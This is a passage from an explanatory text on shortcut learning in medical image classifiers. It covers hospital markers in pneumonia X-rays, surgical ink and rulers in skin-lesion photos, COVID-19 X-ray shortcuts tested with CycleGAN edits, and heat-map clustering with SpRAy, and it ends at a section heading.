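Zech and colleagues compared their pneumonia networks' performance across hospitals before making the heat maps. They write that they planned the additional analysis after this comparison, and their preprint, posted four months earlier, describes the same order. To find out whether a network could recognise a hospital from an X-ray, they trained another network to do only that. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

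The paper's heat maps show which parts of an X-ray helped this network name the hospital. Averaged over a sample of X-rays, the maps show especially strong contributions from the corners. On individual images, a bright area coincides with the metal token that technicians place on or beside the patient to mark left or right. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token is a good clue to which hospital took the X-ray.

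These maps show only that the token identifies the hospital and that a network can learn to recognise it. They don't show that the pneumonia network used the token, though later papers sometimes cite them as evidence that it did. A pneumonia network trained on the same images could have learned to recognise the token too, since knowing the hospital would improve its score.

The maps also indicate that painting over the token would have left the hospital recognisable from most of the picture. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 squares and counted the squares that were enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The average was 35.7 squares per image, and no image had fewer than 21. The team suggests that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images may be responsible.

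Zech and colleagues confirmed this with an experiment that did not depend on heat maps. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, a newly trained network scored 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 9.9 per cent and the NIH's was 0.1 per cent, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683.

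This is good evidence that the networks used the difference between hospitals, because the team controlled that difference. The improvement on familiar hospitals is well beyond chance. The apparent decline at Indiana is less certain, since the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The experiment can't show which cue the networks used, and the team did not test the pneumonia network on images with the tokens removed.

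No hospital was using these networks, so there was no working system to correct. The closest thing to a repair was balancing the pneumonia rates, which removed the false improvement and left a network with a modest AUC of about 0.74.

### Maps of a disease network

After the preprint, Zech published a different set of maps in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* These explain a network trained on NIH images to diagnose disease, so they bear more directly on the question. For each of the 49 squares, he calculated the probability of disease from that square alone, divided it by the rate in the whole dataset, and took the logarithm. With a pneumonia rate of 1.2 per cent, a square with a probability of 2.4 per cent gets +0.69 and one with a probability of 0.6 per cent gets −0.69.

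The network gave one patient with signs of pneumonia a 5 per cent probability of having it, higher than for 97.5 per cent of the images in the dataset. The suspicious areas were mostly in the lower right lung, but the heat map's strongest positive squares lay along the bottom edge of the image. Two of the most suspicious parts of the lung had negative values. For another patient, a visible abnormality in the upper right lung counted heavily against pneumonia, while the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the left-right markers counted in favour.

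Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so patients with portable scans are more likely to have disease. The network seems to have used the same cue for an enlarged heart. In one patient's heat map, the heart had high values, as it should, but so did the PORTABLE label. In another patient, who had an ordinary scan, the area around the marker lowered the prediction.

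The negative values are the most troubling part of these maps. In the two pneumonia examples, the network ranked the patient as fairly high risk but counted diseased lung as evidence of health. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so it would have left those areas blank on a map of the same network.

Here the heat maps may have revealed something that an external test would miss. Zech points out that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients. A network that relied on that cue would be of little use to a doctor checking for pneumonia, who already knows that the patient is too ill to get out of bed.

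The suspicion remains unconfirmed. The post shows a handful of images, and the NIH dataset doesn't record which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how strongly portable scans were associated with disease. He could have tested that one cue simply by covering the word PORTABLE and running the network again.

### Ink on the same moles

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple surgical dye. Photographs of dangerous lesions may therefore contain ink more often than photographs of harmless ones, and a network could use the ink as a shortcut for identifying them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether ink affected a network for recognising melanoma. They suspected it because such marking is routine and because they knew that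 rulers in photographs had already caused difficulties, not because of a heat map.

One study tested a neural network on images of the same 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink, and also on cropped images. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and that the network wrongly flagged significantly more of the benign moles when they were marked. For a patient, a false alarm can mean an unnecessary operation.

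An ordinary collection of photographs can't show whether a network is responding to ink or to the features that led a clinic to use it. Suppose a clinic inks 50 moles that look dangerous and leaves 50 ordinary ones unmarked. A good network would give the inked group higher scores because those moles look worse. If the same mole is photographed with and without ink, its shape and colour can't explain a difference between the scores.

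A heat map would be weaker evidence here than the paired photographs. Bright colour over the ink would suggest that the ink influenced the score, but a plain gradient map wouldn't show whether the ink raised or lowered it. Even a map with positive and negative values wouldn't show how many moles crossed the threshold for a melanoma warning. The paired photographs show both, with no need for a heat map.

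These results don't show how the network came to react to ink. The obvious explanation is that inked lesions in its training images were more often melanomas. Someone with access to those images could check this by counting. But a general reaction to dark or purple areas near a mole would produce the same result in the paired images.

Unlike the pneumonia networks, the network that Winkler and colleagues tested was already approved as a medical device for the European market, so the error could have affected patients. The advice in Healio's headline is to avoid skin markings in the photographs. A clinic can do that at once by taking the picture before drawing on the skin, but this does not fix the network, and it protects patients only where staff know about the problem.

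### The ruler story

People usually trace the companion story about rulers to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), whose *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* replied to letters in a dermatology journal. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* gives the familiar version, in which a network trained to diagnose malignant skin lesions was actually detecting rulers. Dermatologists put rulers in photographs to record a lesion's size, and have more reason to when a lesion worries them.

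That habit makes the claim plausible but hard to prove. If photographs with rulers receive higher cancer scores, the network may be responding to the ruler, or the lesions beside rulers may look more dangerous. A heat map that highlighted the ruler would favour the first explanation. Photographing each lesion with and without the ruler would settle the question, as it did in the ink study.

The short version of the story also overstates the ruler's influence. A network can give a ruler some weight and still base most of its score on the lesion. To show that it had learned to detect rulers instead of cancer, someone would have to find that its answers followed the ruler even when the lesion indicated the opposite. The usual retelling doesn't describe such a test, any clinic that used the network, or any repair to it. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about training photographs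 than as evidence that heat maps catch errors.

### What a bright region leaves open

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but a person has to work out why. Zech could see that the bottom edge of an X-ray raised the pneumonia prediction, but he could only suggest reasons. The framing might indicate which scanner or scanning procedure was used. A scanner might serve a ward with more pneumonia, or its images might go to a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more readily. These explanations would all produce the same heat map, but each would call for a different correction.

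Some cues affect the whole image, so a heat map could highlight almost any part of it without indicating the cause. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish two groups of portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The pneumonia rates were 41.1 and 32.8 per cent respectively, so a diagnostic network could improve its predictions by identifying the department. The team later looked through the images and discovered that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the computer system stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white instead of black.

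A bright area over the lungs is weak evidence that the network has detected disease. A single square from most parts of an NIH X-ray was enough to identify the hospital. A pneumonia network could pick up that hospital signal from squares over the lungs, and the map would look just as a radiologist would hope. The network may also be responding to a tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A highlighted corner is stronger evidence that the network is using something other than disease, because pneumonia does not appear in the corner of an X-ray.

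Heat maps are better at raising suspicion of a shortcut than at ruling one out. A hospital that uses them for reassurance is most likely to miss shortcuts that overlap with the organ under examination. Altering the suspected cue and running the model again gives a firmer answer, as researchers later did with COVID-19 X-rays.

### Later work on similar cues

The pneumonia networks were from an earlier generation, with about seven million parameters each, and used heavily shrunken X-rays. Zech and colleagues thought the shrinking might encourage shortcuts, because it removes fine details of disease but leaves large markers visible. Higher-resolution images might therefore help, but a later study of knee X-rays gives little reason to expect the problem to go away.

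That study used more than 25,000 knee X-rays. Dartmouth Health reports that its models relied on differences in equipment and on markers of the clinical site, and could seemingly predict whether a patient drank beer. According to ZME Science, they identified the clinical site with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Attempts to remove these cues helped only marginally, because the models learned other hidden patterns. This fits the earlier finding that the hospital can be identified from most parts of an X-ray. If the identifying information is spread throughout the image, covering the marker that a heat map highlights will not remove that information.

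In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) present a way to name the things a heat map highlights. Their method uses a second program to outline and name the things in each picture, then averages the heat-map values within each outline. In a controlled test with watermarked animal photographs, the watermark averaged 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Naming the watermark makes it possible to notice it even when it moves from corner to corner. Hinns and Martens also point out that an average for ink alone means little until someone compares it with the average for the lesion. The method can name only what the second program can outline, so it cannot identify something like inverted colours.

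With newer network designs, even the location a heat map highlights may be less certain. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. They used breast ultrasound images on which experts had outlined the lesions. They made each heat map by measuring how closely the network's summary of the whole image resembled its description of each patch. A standard transformer classified the images reliably, but its highest-valued patches often lay outside the lesion. ResNet-50, an older type of network, tended to have its highest values on the lesion.

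Bai and colleagues interpret this as reliance on background shortcuts. But research they cite on ordinary photographs suggests that transformers can store information about the whole image in patches unrelated to the subject. A patch of healthy tissue might instead score highly because it holds information that the network gathered from the lesion. Blanking out the lesion and the background separately, to see which change alters the diagnosis, would help distinguish between these explanations.

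## COVID-19 X-ray models tested with altered images

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used heat maps to examine networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays, then altered the X-rays to test what they had inferred from the maps (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). Several research groups had reported high accuracy at this task early in the pandemic, and DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built and audited hundreds of models because chance variation in training can produce different models from the same instructions.

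### Separate collections for positive and negative X-rays

Many of the published models used COVID-19 images from one collection and negative images from another, and DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. Their negatives were the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used, all from one American institution. Their positives came from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of 408 X-rays taken largely from figures in scientific papers. The preprint describes all 408 as positive, although its data summary gives the positive share as 76.5 per cent. Either way, every positive image came from GitHub-COVID and almost every negative one from the NIH, so a program that recognised only the collection would have had an AUC above 0.99.

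Training a network to ignore anything that reveals an image's source, one of the usual remedies, also fails here. It works if each source supplies both ill and healthy patients. In this case the source and the diagnosis were practically the same label, so a network that ignored one would have to ignore the other.

DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a dataset that looked better matched and that they expected to offer fewer shortcuts. It contained 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region, all published by the same research team. But the two collections came from different periods, and technicians had taken the X-rays differently. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1 per cent of the positive images and 4.7 per cent of the negative ones. A model that used only the direction of the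 beam would have an AUC of about 0.77.

### Half the performance lost

The team tested each network on new X-rays from its own collections and then on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues give these AUCs in the preprint:

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same collections | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

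Guessing scores 0.5, so the first network's margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26, which the team reports as a loss of about half its performance. The network trained in Valencia lost about 60 per cent by the same calculation.

The near-perfect scores were suspicious in themselves, because a COVID-19 infection does not always reach the lungs, and when it doesn't, an X-ray shows no sign of it. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists recognised the disease with an AUC of 0.67, and an AI algorithm that estimated each patient's probability of COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.68.

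DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop in performance. Two simpler models, which should be less able to memorise oddities of their training images, had an equally large drop. Training the network to recognise only COVID-19, instead of 15 conditions at once, did not reduce the drop either. "Positive" may also have meant different things in the two datasets. Images from scientific papers probably show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. The team therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. Shortcuts were still the best explanation, but these tests did not identify them.

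The team then used heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. The maps also often highlighted left-right markers, whose style differed between the collections, and arrows that appeared only in GitHub-COVID. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region. The team suspected differences in how patients stood or in the direction of the beam, but the heat map can't show which of these was responsible.

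### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

To see what distinguished the collections, the team trained networks to redraw X-rays. The method, CycleGAN, uses two generators. Generator G turns a negative X-ray into one that looks positive, and generator F does the reverse. Each has an opponent called a discriminator, which tries to tell real images from generated ones. For G, the contest has this score:

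L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

Here x is a real negative X-ray, y is a real positive one, and E means the average over many images. D_Y is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is a real positive. If D_Y is 0.9 for a real positive and 0.2 for a generated one, the score is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D_Y is 0.7 for its image, the score falls to log 0.9 + log 0.3, or about −1.31. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and G to lower it, so each has to keep improving as the other does.

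With this score alone, G could replace every patient's chest with somebody else's. A second score discourages that:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. An X-ray that passes through G and then F should come back unchanged, which makes the generators more likely to preserve the patient's anatomy. The method doesn't need paired X-rays of the same person with and without COVID-19. Training each network took about a week on one graphics processor.

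When the generator G made an X-ray look positive, it made both lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The generators also often added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. Neural networks could therefore learn both real signs of disease and several shortcuts from these data.

An altered image can show more than a heat map because it shows what changed as well as where. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual* that the relevant information in medical images often lies in texture and structure. On a heat map, a bright patch over the lungs looks the same whether the model is responding to disease or to the scanner's contrast. An altered image would show disease as haze in the lungs and the scanner's effect as a change in contrast.

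These generators learned from the two collections and not from the COVID-19 classifiers, so they might have altered something the classifiers did not use. The team therefore gave the altered X-rays to the classifiers, which reliably switched their answers. The alterations must have included cues the classifiers used, but this test could not separate the effects of lungs, markers and borders because all three could change in the same image.

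### Swapping the markers

The team edited X-rays by hand to test individual features. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image and ran the classifier again. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The preprint reports the outputs as log odds, L, which convert to probabilities as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

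| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray given the positive image's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray with its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Cutting and pasting part of an image can change a network's output whatever the patch contains, so each edit needed a control. The team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size and counted how many had a larger effect in the same direction. With r such patches out of n, the p-value is (r + 1) / (n + 1). The published p-values imply that none of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. They also imply that four random patches had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and four had a larger effect than the shoulders.

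The earlier pneumonia study lacked this check, as nobody had tested the disease network with the markers removed. The test confirms that the COVID-19 classifier used the marker in these images, but it doesn't show that the marker alone determined the diagnosis. At a threshold of 50 per cent, none of the three edits would have changed the answer, although the second came very close. The p-values compare edits to the same images, so they don't show how many patients' results depended on a marker.

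### Shortcuts that survive an external test

Markers stop helping a model when a new hospital uses different ones, but other shortcuts can carry over. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in both datasets. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 60 per cent of positive patients and 40 per cent of negative patients are men. A model that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.6 at both, so the external test would not reveal the shortcut.

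Beam direction is a less convincing example in these data. Front-to-back X-rays made up 40 per cent of the NIH images and 26 per cent of GitHub-COVID, but in Valencia they were far more common among positives, so a model that had learned the first pattern would do worse there. Patient position is a better candidate, because the team found that differences in position carried over between the datasets.

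DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They did not measure this share directly, but inferred it from the half of the performance that disappeared in external testing and the shortcuts that could account for part of the rest. They also argue that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Two of their findings support this. Some shortcuts still worked on external data, so an external test can miss them, and the marker experiment identified a specific cue, which cannot be done from an AUC alone.

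However, the first signs of a problem came from the way the datasets had been put together and from the external test, which revealed the loss before the team examined any heat maps. Some shortcuts are also easier to find by examining the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a check that needs no diagnostic model. It uses networks that each test for one image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative images, the property is a possible shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The evidence therefore supports requiring explanation alongside data checks and external tests. DeGrave and colleagues also call for external validation.

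The models were research systems, so there was no working product to correct. The researchers recommend collecting and processing training X-rays to match the patients a future system would be used on. They also recommend training models on more clinically relevant labels, such as a grade for the disease visible on an X-ray.

### A COVID-19 model in 12 hospitals

A different model, trained partly on the same public images, did reach hospitals. Sun, Peng and colleagues report in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* that it went live across 12 Minnesota hospitals on 10 November 2020, although the University of Minnesota had already reported in *Researchers develop algorithm to analyze chest X-rays for COVID-19* (1 October 2020) that all 12 were using it. The developers trained it mostly on images from the hospitals' own patients and added public ones, including GitHub-COVID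 and the Valencia positives. To limit shortcuts, they kept only the lungs from each X-ray.

The model's AUC was above 0.95 on public collections, which the team called unrealistic. It was 0.76 at Indiana University, 0.72 at Emory University and 0.70 in live use. Applied Radiology's *AI-Based Tools Haven’t Reached Diagnostic Potential In COVID-19* reports that the model was significantly less accurate than radiologists. The hospitals recorded the model's score for research, so it is unclear whether the score influenced treatment.

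Ordinary performance testing exposed this gap without any explanation of the model. Shortcuts in the public images are a plausible cause of the inflated score, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Sun and colleagues also note that mild COVID-19 may show few signs on an X-ray.

Isolating the lungs in an X-ray doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) still found a strong bias from the image source. Better data help only partly. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published model designs on X-rays from the British health service. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients abroad, and they routinely failed on mild cases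 and on patients with other lung conditions.

### Dermatologists describe what changed

Some of the same researchers later used altered images to audit skin cancer classifiers, including products available to the public. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from 2023, examined five:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
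- the 2018 version of ModelDerm, a later version of which received European approval
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition

This time the team trained each generator together with the classifier it was meant to explain. From one photograph, the generator made two similar versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The team also changed the training so that the generator altered a feature only if that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. This addressed the weakness of the COVID-19 generators, which had learned only how the collections differed.

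Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without information that might bias them. They chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. Over thousands of images, their notes showed which features each classifier used.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
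| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
| Irregular pigment pattern | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Sound |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Varied by classifier | Debatable, may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Often towards benign in magnified photographs | Debatable, may reflect body location |
| Pinker image | Varied by classifier | Almost certainly unsound, probably lighting or colour balance |

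All five classifiers also tended to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy. A generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so it is unclear from the generated images which of the two affected the classifiers. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin.

The team independently confirmed the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 magnified photographs. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' notes. The team could not test most other features this way because existing tools could not alter one, such as a pigment pattern, without changing something else.

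The generated images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly called one lesion malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. The lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin contributed to another of Scanoma's false alarms. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it might have recognised if the lesion had been lighter and redder and the skin less hairy, although dermatologists would not normally regard a darker lesion as safer.

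Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which altered image looked malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real lesions more accurately, so reasons that looked sound did not guarantee accuracy. The method also depends on people noticing and naming a difference, and they could miss a subtle change that has a large effect.

DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heat maps would have missed most of these features. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, Su-In Lee explains that skin features can overlap and differ mainly in texture and tone. The account mentions no correction to either app.

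### More realistic altered images

Newer methods often use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in small steps. A classifier can guide those steps towards an image that it would classify differently. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) tested this approach on images of the retina, and eye specialists could hardly distinguish the results from real images. Realistic altered images are easier for doctors to interpret, but they may not show everything the classifier used. The study evaluated the images and was not an audit for shortcuts.

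*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) describes diffusion methods that include tools for detecting misleading correlations. Developers built these methods on standard image collections, so their value for medical audits still needs testing on clinical images.

PanDerm is a newer skin cancer model than those in the five-classifier audit. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that it correctly cleared 94 per cent of benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on benign and malignant lesions, so PanDerm caught about 70 per cent of the malignant ones. These figures don't reveal whether it relies on hair or colour balance, but repeating the colour-shift experiment would test whether it relies on colour balance.

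## Searching many explanations at once for hidden flaws

The dermatologists who audited the five skin cancer classifiers compared thousands of altered images. Most people who check a model look at far fewer explanations, so they can easily miss a flaw that affects only a few cases. Suppose a shortcut influences 1 per cent of a network's answers. Someone who opens 100 heat maps at random has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no affected image. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300 heat maps. Perhaps three of those would look odd, and they are easy to dismiss as noise. Hinns and Martens add that a heat map may not reveal a shortcut in every image where the network relies on it.

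A program can compute explanations for the whole dataset and group the similar ones, so that a person only has to inspect a few groups. That person is likely to notice if forty heat maps all highlight the same corner.

### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.) They applied SpRAy to models trained on everyday photographs, one of which recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data.

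SpRAy begins with a heat map for every image, usually made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels:

R_ij = (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j

R_j is the part of the score that has reached unit j, z_ij is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, and R_ij is the part of R_j that goes back to unit i. If a unit holds 6 points and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two units below, those units get 4 and 2 points. The total stays the same at each layer, so the pixel values add up to the output score.

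The program then usually shrinks the heat maps and calculates how similar each pair is:

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between heat maps i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, the similarity score is 1 for identical heat maps, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. One common version keeps only the scores between near neighbours and sets the others to zero.

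The spectral step turns this table of similarities, S, into a short description of each heat map. The program computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of S's row totals and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues each contain one number per heat map, and closely linked heat maps get nearly equal numbers. Suppose there are four heat maps, and the only links are between the first and second and between the third and fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. In real data the groups are rarely so separate. A standard clustering program groups the descriptions, a second program plots them as dots, and a person looks at the images in each cluster.

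*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies these steps to brain scans and averages the heat maps within each group. It traces the shortcut learning to skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything outside the brain before training. Removing irrelevant parts of an image can leave a shortcut behind, as with cropping COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs.

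Brain scans suit SpRAy because the brain is in roughly the same position in each one. Hinns and Martens note that SpRAy groups heat maps mainly by where the bright areas are. If a watermark is in different corners of different images, SpRAy will probably return several small clusters instead of one large one, and a person may not realise that the clusters have the same cause. People can compare the eigenvalues by hand when there are only a few classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that this is not feasible with many classes, and extends SpRAy to rank suspicious ones automatically.

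### SpRAy on known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on shortcuts they already knew about, so they could count how often it was right. Most of their datasets contained 1,000 images, and the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in as few as 10 of those images. Two datasets were medical. In one, networks had to find breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. In the other, they had to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, which correlates with size but should be judged by the layers of cells around the follicle.

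SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine dataset versions. It was nearly perfect on artificial images of squares, where the shortcut was background brightness. For one version of the tissue images, 9 of the 11 images it put in the smallest group belonged there. On photographs of faces with a watermark of varying strength, only 6 of the 30 images in one of its groups belonged there. It found no usable groups when the shortcut was a person's gender.

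Even the successes took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have reproduced the results. They also found that the clarity of the heat maps didn't reliably predict the quality of the groups, so a person can't judge the search by whether individual heat maps make sense.

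SpRAy grouped a few of the tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture instead of by colour cast. This failure was arguably a discovery, because all the images with bars happened to be in the healthy class, so the network could have used the bar as a shortcut. Delzer and Bender did not test whether it did.

Correction can fail when the groups contain mistakes. Four of the correction methods required identifying which images contained the shortcut. When they used SpRAy's groups for the tissue images, three of them lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1 per cent to between 32.2 and 38.6 per cent. For the follicle images, three of the four raised it. Another method, which used altered images and needed no groups, raised average accuracy across the follicle groups from 72.5 to 83.9 per cent but left the average for those tissue images unchanged. In that method, a second, unbiased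 model judged each altered image in place of a human expert.

SpRAy was the only clustering search in the comparison, so the results don't show how it compares with others of its kind. They suggest that it works best at finding simple, obvious shortcuts, which people are most likely to notice without it.

### Coloured patches beside moles

The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images from many research groups, contains a shortcut of this kind. Some of the images came from a study of moles in children, and according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the photographers put large, colourful patches next to healthy lesions. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that, in a version of the data that several later studies used, half the non-cancerous images contain a patch.

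A network can therefore learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. This is potentially worse than the false alarms caused by surgical ink, because the network could miss a cancer.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, did not need a clustering search to find the problem. They suspected it because researchers already knew that skin lesion images contain artefacts. When they inserted patches into images of malignant lesions, a network made more wrong diagnoses. They then edited the training images so that a patch no longer distinguished one class from the other, and retrained the network. According to the editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”*, this method largely removed the shortcut.

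Rieger and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, used explanations to repair the network. They marked the patches in the training images and penalised the network during training for giving those areas importance. Afterwards, the heat maps showed the network ignoring the patches. But the repaired network, like the original, had also learned that malignant lesions more often have a ruler beside them, because the penalty applied only to the patches. The researchers' program for marking patches looked for colours far from a typical white person's skin tone, so it would need adjusting for an archive with more images of dark skin.

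Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these repairs. Suppose 500 harmless lesions have a patch and 500 do not. The original network classifies all of the first group and 80 per cent of the second correctly, or 900 in total. The repaired network classifies 88 per cent of each group correctly, or 880 in total. It is less accurate overall but more accurate on lesions without patches, and a clinic that doesn't use patches will see only those.

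*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports results separately for each group of images. It finds that ordinary networks are less accurate on harmless lesions without patches, and that training with marked patches helps even though the markings miss other shortcuts. More recently, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) tested a correction on the same problem, using copies of the images with the patch covered by clean skin from elsewhere in the picture. These studies concern research networks, and none reports a correction to a product in clinical use.

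### Flaws inherited from earlier training

Developers often build a diagnostic network on top of a general model that has already learned to summarise images, sometimes without labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a preprint of work published in 2025, Kauffmann and colleagues examined such general models using explanations based on relevance propagation. They found that models trained without labels often rely on irrelevant cues too. Because many networks can be built on the same general model, a flaw in how it summarises images may affect several diagnostic tools whose developers never saw the original data.

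In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a network's components, instead of its heat maps, for an inherited flaw. The network was a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. It divides each image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads, which are components that determine how much information to take from each patch. One head gave up to 34.6 per cent of its attention to a single patch, while no other head gave more than 12.4 per cent.

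When the researchers ran chest X-rays through the network, the head often focused on text in the top left corner. In 123 of 200 images from the GitHub-COVID collection, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. The researchers then replaced the corner with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images but hardly changed in the others, which is good evidence that the text attracted the head's attention. The bias persisted in 121 of the 123 images after the whole network was trained further on chest X-rays.

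Whether the head affects diagnoses is much less clear. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, and the diagnosis changed for 10 of the 200 images. The change was no more common in images where the head focused on the corner (4.9 per cent) than in the others (5.2 per cent). When they also switched off two more suspicious heads, these figures rose to 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the text signal is spread over other components, so removing three heads leaves it intact, but the results would be the same if the diagnosis barely used the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

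### Chest drains

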